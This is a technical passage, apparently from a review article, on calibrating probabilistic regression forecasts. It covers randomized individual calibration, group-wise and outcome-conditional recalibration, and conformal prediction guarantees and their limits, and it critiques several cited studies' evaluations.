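Zhao and colleagues train a neural network to output the mean and standard deviation of a normal forecast. It minimizes

(1 − α) × average of |h[xᵢ, rᵢ](yᵢ) − rᵢ| + α × average negative log-likelihood.

The first term rewards calibration and the second favours sharp forecasts near the outcome. Setting α = 1 gives ordinary likelihood training.

Two theorems connect the seed condition to groups. The first implies that if the PIT value is within 0.01 of the seed in all but 0.01% of cases, the calibration error is at most 0.02 on all but 1% of inputs. Confirming the 0.01% limit with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 held-out cases without an exception.

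The second theorem turns this into a bound for any group that makes up at least 20% of the population. The bad 1% of inputs can make up at most 5% of such a group, so the group's error is at most 0.02 + 0.01/0.20 = 0.07. The proof contains a tighter bound of 0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.044, since no error exceeds 0.5. The looser bound is weak, because the pooled forecaster's error of 0.074 in each group only just exceeds it.

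### Experiments on crime and credit

In the first experiment, Zhao and colleagues predicted neighbourhood crime rates from features such as racial composition. They measured calibration on the worst-calibrated group containing 20% of the test data. They also split the data at the median of each feature, combined these splits in pairs, and measured calibration on the worst-calibrated of the resulting groups. Smaller values of α almost always gave better calibration on both measures, but less sharp forecasts. The 2018 recalibration method improved average calibration but not calibration on the worst-calibrated group. With ordinary training, the worst-calibrated of the feature-defined groups had above-median shares of Black residents and of homes with fewer than three bedrooms. After recalibration, it had above-median shares of immigrants and dense housing.

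The second experiment simulated a bank that approves an applicant if the forecast gives at most a 25% chance that their creditworthiness is below a threshold. If the forecasts are calibrated on average and the applicants are a random sample, at most 25% of applicants can be both unqualified and approved. The limit no longer holds if people apply because they expect the bank to overrate them. In the simulation, strategic customers knew their own creditworthiness and used earlier cases to learn when applying would benefit them. The bank earned less with the randomized forecaster than with ordinary training when applicants were random, and more when they were strategic.

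This setting suited the method because the inputs almost determined the creditworthiness score, which was a classifier's output plus a little noise. The protection also requires the bank to draw only one seed per person, since someone who could reapply would eventually get a favorable one.

### What randomization costs

Randomized individual calibration is much weaker than the deterministic kind. A useless forecaster can achieve it almost perfectly by predicting, for every input, a normal distribution with an enormous standard deviation c and mean −cΦ⁻¹(r). The Cauchy forecaster of Levi and colleagues, with its random spreads, is also individually calibrated in this sense, because its PIT values are uniform at every input. Users also can't average several random forecasts to get a stable one, because averaging destroys the calibration.

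Noisy outcomes are also a problem, because the seed condition must hold for every likely outcome at an input, which requires a forecast much wider than the noise. Suppose the seed is 0.5 and the outcome is one noise standard deviation above its mean. A forecast as wide as the noise gives a PIT value of 0.84, and getting it down to 0.54 takes a forecast ten times as wide. Even the true distribution does badly on the calibration term, because its PIT values are unrelated to the seed and differ from it by 1/3 on average. Zhao and colleagues therefore recommend the method for outcomes that are almost deterministic given the input, where the uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned.

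Liu and colleagues add that a flexible network can minimize the training loss by memorizing the data. For each training case, it can place the forecast so that the PIT value equals the seed, and shrink the standard deviation towards zero. This flaw is in the training objective, not the definition, and checking held-out cases would reveal it.

Chung, Neiswanger and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Pinball Loss*, tested the method on ten prediction tasks from a nuclear fusion device, each with 468 input features. Its average calibration error was between 8% and 17%, compared with 2% to 5% for their own loss, which combines calibration and sharpness. They suspect that the method's Gaussian forecasts suit fusion data poorly. Results on the eight UCI datasets were mixed.

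### Other ways to protect groups

Chung and colleagues propose a simpler technique, group batching. Neural networks usually learn from random batches of training cases, which resemble the whole population. Group batching also uses batches of cases with similar inputs, so that the loss penalizes miscalibration within each group. Average calibration also improved on six of the eight UCI datasets with their own loss and on seven with the pinball loss, although the forecasts often became wider.

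*BEiTScore++* (2026), a method for scoring image captions, applies the idea to clusters of similar images. It also calibrates its intervals within each cluster, then uses the most cautious correction for every cluster. This protects the worst cluster but widens the intervals for the others.

Some evaluations of adversarial group calibration can't detect the problem it is meant to address. Liu and colleagues compute it by sampling subsets of the test cases and reporting the largest calibration error, and Chung and colleagues also describe their subgroups as random. If the sampling ignores the inputs, the PIT values in each subset are a random sample of the pooled ones, so the score can't distinguish the pooled forecaster from the ideal one. On the "power" data, for example, Liu and colleagues report an average error of 0.011 for the 2018 method and a worst-subset error of 0.065, a difference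 that chance could explain. A meaningful check has to define groups by their inputs, as the median splits in the crime experiment did.

Zhao and Ermon, who had worked on the randomized method, later proposed insuring users against wrong forecasts instead (*Right Decisions from Wrong Predictions*, 2020). In their example, Alice gains $10 if a treatment works and loses $2 if it fails. The forecast gives it a 50% chance of working, so she expects to gain $4. She can secure that amount, without anyone having to verify her individual forecast, by betting with the forecaster: she pays $6 if the treatment works and receives $6 if it fails. If the true chance is only 10%, the forecaster loses $4.80 on average. Across many users, however, the forecaster can adjust its forecasts so that its average loss tends to zero, even if some users try to exploit it.

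### Calibration for particular outcomes

Sometimes the cases that matter share an outcome rather than an input, such as floods or market crashes. Selecting these cases and checking their ordinary PIT values doesn't work, because unusually low outcomes have low PIT values even under a perfect forecast. Wessel and Allen (2026), in *Towards Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Events of Interest via Outcome-Conditional Recalibration*, therefore restrict the forecast to the same range as the outcomes. For a range from a to b, they require two things:

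- Among outcomes in the range, the conditional PIT value, (F(Y) − F(a)) / (F(b) − F(a)), is uniform.
- The average predicted probability of the range equals the frequency with which outcomes fall in it.

For example, if a forecast gives a 5% chance of a negative electricity price and a 1% chance of a price below −€20, a price of −€20 has a conditional PIT value of 0.2. The first condition tests the predicted severity of negative prices, and the second tests their predicted frequency.

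Unlike the 2018 condition, distribution calibration implies these two, so the pooled forecaster passes again. This check therefore complements a check on groups of inputs but can't replace it. Users also don't know which range an outcome belongs to until it has occurred.

The repair applies quantile recalibration one interval at a time:

1. Divide the possible outcomes into intervals.
2. In each interval, fit an increasing map to the conditional PIT values of the outcomes that fell there, and apply it to that part of every forecast.
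3. Multiply the probability of each interval by a constant and rescale each forecast so that its probabilities sum to one. Choose the constants so that the average probabilities match the observed frequencies.
4. Join the pieces into one continuous CDF.

The result meets both conditions on the data used for fitting, but it need not satisfy the 2018 condition. Wessel and Allen also test a variant that applies ordinary quantile recalibration afterwards.

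They compared the methods on ten datasets with between 768 and 45,730 cases, using Bayesian linear regression and a neural network. Each test used five intervals with equal numbers of outcomes, and the results are averages over ten random splits of the data. The new method had lower errors on both conditions than the 2018 method and that of Kuleshov and Deshpande, on every dataset with both models. With linear regression on the "protein" data, quantile recalibration cut the overall calibration error from 0.0176 to 0.0001, but the average error within intervals fell only from 0.445 to 0.328. The new method reduced the average error within intervals to 0.0006.

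This comparison used the same intervals for fitting and testing. Wessel and Allen's table shows that their method did not always beat the others on finer intervals, although they write that it did. When fitted on five intervals and tested on twenty, their method had an error of 0.080, against 0.072 for Kuleshov and Deshpande's. On intervals that single out the highest outcomes, the errors were 0.155 and 0.119. Anyone who cares about extreme outcomes therefore has reason to fit the method on intervals that isolate them.

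Wessel and Allen did this in a study of hourly German electricity prices in 2019 and 2020. Prices turn negative when generation exceeds demand, which happened in 1.9% of hours from 2015 to 2020. They put negative prices in one interval and divided the other prices into four. The table also gives the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which is the squared gap between the forecast CDF and a step from 0 to 1 at the actual outcome, added up over all values.

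| Method | Overall calibration error | Error on negative prices | Predicted / actual frequency of negative prices | CRPS (€/MWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recalibration | 0.0009 | 0.0611 | 0.94 | 2.65 |
| Quantile recalibration (2018) | 0.0008 | 0.0636 | 0.97 | 2.67 |
| Kuleshov and Deshpande | 0.0006 | 0.1290 | 1.14 | 2.78 |
| Wessel and Allen | 0.0004 | 0.0051 | 1.05 | 2.70 |
| Wessel and Allen, then quantile recalibration | 0.0010 | 0.0082 | 1.04 | 2.71 |

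Every method appears very well calibrated overall, with an error of at most 0.001. But the original model exaggerated how far prices would fall below zero, and neither older method corrected this. The 2018 method's error of 0.0636 corresponds to a typical gap of about 8 percentage points between the conditional calibration curve and the diagonal. Wessel and Allen reduced the gap to about 2 points, but the CRPS was 2% higher than without recalibration.

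The 2018 method predicted how often negative prices occur most accurately, so the gain is entirely in predicting how far below zero prices fall. That gain also rests on few cases, because Wessel and Allen refitted the maps every week on the previous 182 days, which would contain only about 80 to 150 negative prices at the rates they report. Their formal guarantee covers only those past prices, so the evidence that the method works on new prices is purely empirical.

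## What conformal prediction guarantees and what it leaves open

Wessel and Allen's guarantee covers only the data used for fitting, and Kuleshov and colleagues promise calibration only with enough data. Conformal prediction's guarantee applies to the next case and holds at any sample size and for any model, however poor, but only on average across cases.

### Split conformal prediction

The most common version needs a trained model, n held-out cases that played no part in training, and a score that measures how badly an outcome fits the forecast. A simple score is the absolute error, |y − μ(x)|. For 90% intervals, the procedure is:

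1. Compute the score of each held-out case and sort the scores.
2. Take the k-th smallest score, q, where k is 0.9(n + 1) rounded up.
3. For a new input, predict every value whose score would be at most q. With the absolute error, this is the interval μ(x) ± q.

The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the held-out cases and the new one is equally likely. The new score then has the same chance of taking any of the n + 1 ranks, so it is among the k smallest with probability k/(n + 1), which is at least 90%. With 100 held-out cases, k is 91 and the coverage is 91/101, or 90.1%. With fewer than nine cases, k exceeds n, and the procedure must return the whole real line.

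Exchangeability holds for independent draws from one population but not for a time series that drifts. The model has to be fitted to separate data because its errors on training cases tend to be smaller than its errors on new ones. Ties between scores can raise the coverage above k/(n + 1) but cannot lower it. The guarantee holds even if the model is inaccurate, although a better model usually gives narrower intervals.

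### The link to quantile recalibration

The PIT value can also serve as the score. To get a new 90% quantile, the analyst finds the k-th smallest held-out PIT value and uses the model's quantile at that level. This is nearly the same as the 2018 recalibration method, and Dheur and Ben Taieb (2023) prove in *A Large-Scale Study of Probabilistic Calibration in Neural Network Regression* that the two are identical if the recalibration map divides the count of PIT values by n + 1 instead of n.

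With 100 held-out cases, the ordinary map reaches 0.90 at the 90th smallest PIT value, and a new PIT value falls below that value with probability 90/101, or 89.1%. The adjusted map reaches 0.90 at the 91st, which raises the probability to 91/101, or 90.1%. *Modular Conformal Calibration* (2022) bounds the 2018 algorithm's error by 1/(n + 1), a guarantee that the 2018 paper lacked. The guarantee requires held-out data, so it does not cover the experiments in which Kuleshov and colleagues fitted the map on the training set.

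The one-rank adjustment affects coverage much less than which cases happen to be in the calibration set. Dheur and Ben Taieb (2024) point out in *Probabilistic Calibration by Design for Neural Network Regression* that the guaranteed probability is an average over possible held-out calibration sets as well as new cases, but a user has only one calibration set. If the scores are continuous and the cases independent, the true coverage of a nominal 90% interval built from 100 calibration cases lies between about 84% and 95% for 95% of calibration sets. With 1,000 cases, the range is about 88% to 92%.

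The 2023 study also compared calibration methods on 57 tabular datasets of 135 to 50,000 cases each. Dheur and Ben Taieb trained three kinds of neural network on 65% of each dataset, kept 15% for calibration and 10% for testing, and averaged the results over five random splits. Some methods, such as quantile recalibration, used the calibration data to adjust the trained network, while others added a penalty for miscalibration to the training loss. Adjustment after training gave significantly better average calibration for all three kinds of network, but a worse continuous ranked probability score than the penalties for two of them.

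Dheur and Ben Taieb attribute the better calibration to the finite-sample guarantee. This is plausible, but their experiment does not isolate the cause. None of the three recalibration maps they tested has the exact guarantee, and they limited the strength of the penalties so that the ranked probability score would worsen by at most 10%. They are also inconsistent about how many networks were miscalibrated to begin with. They report a p-value of zero for most datasets, but also that the test rejected calibration on only 11 of the 57 datasets. These reports conflict because a p-value of zero would lead to rejection under any correction for multiple tests.

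### Bands of forecast distributions

Vladimir Vovk and colleagues extended conformal prediction from single intervals to whole distributions in 2017, introducing conformal predictive systems. In the split version, the analyst takes each possible value y and counts how many of the n held-out scores are below the score that y would have. Dividing this count by n + 1 gives a lower bound for the CDF at y, and adding one to the count before dividing gives an upper bound. These bounds form a band 1/(n + 1) thick, or about one percentage point for 100 held-out cases.

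Under exchangeability, the conformal band contains a CDF that meets the 2018 condition, but no one can identify it in advance because it depends on the outcome being predicted. Allen, Pescara and Ziegel (2025), in *Residual Distribution Predictive Systems*, explain that a single forecast with this guarantee is generally unattainable, but that any CDF in a thin band should be approximately calibrated. They also show that if the score is the ordinary prediction error, y − μ(x), the band amounts to the distribution of past errors centred on the new prediction. Its width is then the same for every input.

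Allen, Gavrilopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *In-sample calibration yields conformal calibration guarantees*, found a more general construction. It starts from any fitting procedure that is calibrated on its own training data:

1. Add the new input to the data with a made-up outcome, and refit.
2. Repeat this for every possible outcome.
3. At each value y, take the lowest and highest CDF that the refitted forecasts give.

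One of the hypothetical outcomes matches the true one. The forecast fitted with that outcome lies inside the band, and it is calibrated because exchangeability makes the new case equivalent to a random draw from the enlarged dataset.

The same argument works for stricter conditions than the 2018 one. If the procedure sorts cases into bins and predicts the distribution of past outcomes in each bin, the band contains a distribution-calibrated forecast. Allen and colleagues prove that every procedure that is distribution-calibrated on its own training data is a form of binning. Splitting the data into bins makes the band thicker, because its thickness is 1/(m + 1) for a bin with m cases. A thousand cases in one bin give a band 0.1 percentage points thick, but splitting them into 50 equal bins makes it nearly 5 points thick.

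Their other method, conformal isotonic distributional regression, relies on ordering the inputs, for example by predicted mean. Its band is thicker where similar inputs have been rare, so the user can see where the forecast itself is less certain. Both methods outperformed existing conformal predictive systems at predicting European temperatures and lengths of stay in Swiss intensive care units.

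### The guarantee is still an average

In the two-group example, the predicted mean is zero for every case, so scoring by absolute error gives every case the same interval. With plenty of data, this is the pooled forecaster's interval, which covers only 80% of outcomes in the noisy group. The 90% guarantee holds only across the two groups combined.

Dividing the error by the predicted spread lets the interval width vary, but then the intervals are only as good as the spreads. With the reversed forecaster's spreads, conformal prediction gives the same wrong intervals as quantile recalibration.

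Running the procedure separately in each group gives about ±1.64 and ±4.93, which are the correct intervals. Each group then has its own 90% guarantee but needs its own calibration data. If 100 held-out cases divide into two groups of 50, the true coverage in a group can easily be from 81% to 97%, depending on which cases are in the calibration set.

### Why no method can promise coverage at every input

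It would be better to have 90% coverage at each input. Liu and colleagues credit Vovk (2012) and Rina Foygel Barber and coauthors (2021) with showing that a useful method cannot guarantee this in finite samples without assumptions about the data. The argument resembles the proof by Zhao and colleagues that no test can confirm individual calibration:

1. Suppose a method guarantees 90% coverage at every input for any distribution, and that inputs are continuous, so exact values never recur.
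2. Choose an input x and a neighbourhood around it so small that only one case in a million falls inside. Imagine a second world that differs from the first only in this neighbourhood, where every outcome is close to some remote value z.
3. A dataset of 1,000 cases misses the neighbourhood 99.9% of the time. The method therefore almost always receives the same data in both worlds and returns the same interval at x.
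4. In the second world, the interval has to contain z with probability 90%. In the first world it must therefore contain z with probability of at least 89.9%.
5. Since z could be any value, the expected length of the interval is infinite.

A method can satisfy the requirement trivially by predicting the whole real line 90% of the time and nothing at all otherwise.

Zhao and colleagues say the impossibility result does not apply to their randomized forecasts, because the random seed helps make the PIT values uniform and the forecaster doesn't need to know the true distribution. But the trivial method above also succeeds through randomness.

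Allen and colleagues suggest a different workaround, conditioning on the forecast instead of the inputs. This is also a weaker requirement, since the pooled forecast meets it. Neither approach provides informative intervals with guaranteed coverage at each input, which the impossibility result rules out.

### Coverage for chosen groups and features

When nobody knows which groups matter, one can require coverage in every group above a given size, a guarantee that Barber and coauthors studied. A crude way to get it is to raise overall coverage. If at most 5% of all outcomes fall outside their intervals, then at most 10% do so in any group that makes up half the population. In the two-group example, 95% overall coverage gives everyone an interval of ±4.93, which is right for the noisy group but three times as wide as the quiet group needs. Keeping the 10% limit for every group that makes up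 at least a fifth of the population requires 98% overall coverage, which widens the interval to ±6.16.

Isaac Gibbs, John Cherian and Emmanuel Candès (2023) proposed a compromise in *Conformal prediction with conditional guarantees*. The user chooses a linear class of functions of the input, and the method aims for

E[f(X) · (1{Y ∈ C(X)} − 0.9)] = 0

for every function f in the class, where C(X) is the prediction set and 1{…} equals 1 if the outcome is inside it and 0 otherwise. If the class contains only constants, this is ordinary marginal coverage. If it contains the indicator of a group, that group gets 90% coverage, and the groups may overlap. Allowing every function would amount to coverage at each input, which is impossible. The user therefore has to decide in advance which patterns matter, and the guarantee does not extend to patterns outside the class.

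Liu and colleagues still aim for calibration at each input, but they make assumptions about the data to get it. They assume that the quantiles are bounded and change gradually with the input, and that outcomes near each quantile are not too rare. They cite a theorem that shows why some such assumption is necessary. If the outcome can jump between neighbouring inputs, the error of any method can shrink arbitrarily slowly, even when the outcome is always +1 or −1 and the input determines it completely.

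The error bound averages over inputs, so it does not guarantee 90% coverage at any particular input, and errors can still be large at rare inputs. The bound also depends on how fast the true quantiles change, which the user does not know.

Liu and colleagues suggest calibrating on only a few features, such as age and location, to limit the data needed. Given enough data, the forecasts are calibrated for each combination of those features. They are calibrated for each full input only if the omitted features contain no further information about the model's errors.

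On three medical-spending datasets, two versions of the method that reduce the number of features had average calibration errors of 0.005 to 0.024, compared with 0.046 to 0.050 for conformalized quantile regression, a standard conformal method. These errors are calculated over all inputs together, so they do not measure calibration at individual inputs.

### A conformal layer on a recalibrated distribution

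Some models produce only random samples from their forecast, as a weather ensemble does. Wang, Tzeng and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Distributions from Sample-Based Generators*, recalibrate such forecasts in up to three stages, each with its own held-out data:

1. Shift and stretch the samples to remove bias, either by the same amount everywhere or by amounts that depend on the input.
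2. Compute PIT values from the corrected samples, with random tie-breaking, and use them to reweight the samples. This gives a full forecast distribution.
3. If exact coverage is needed, run split conformal prediction with the score |2F(y) − 1|, which measures how far the PIT value is from the middle of its range.

The optional final stage guarantees that a 90% interval has at least 90% coverage. If there are no ties, coverage exceeds 90% by at most 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of cases set aside for that stage. The guarantee applies to each level separately and only on average over inputs. Without this stage, the theory applies to a randomized rank rather than the distribution that users receive, so intervals taken from that distribution can miss their nominal coverage. In three simulations, the 90% intervals covered 88.7% to 89.1% of outcomes.

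One of these simulations shows that averages can conceal large differences between recalibration methods. The errors in the model's bias and spread varied with the input. A uniform correction and an input-dependent one had the same average quantile error, 0.011, and nearly the same coverage, 88.7% and 89.1%. But with the uniform correction, calibration remained uneven across inputs, and the intervals were 34% longer.

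Wang and colleagues also applied the method to precipitation forecasts. In four grid cells over Taiwan, the original 90% intervals covered 76% of outcomes on average. Input-dependent correction and recalibration raised this to 89% but made the intervals about a third longer. The test favoured the method because they assigned cases from 2018 to 2022 to the calibration and test sets at random, which made the cases exchangeable by design. A working forecaster has to calibrate on past weather and predict future weather, which may differ.
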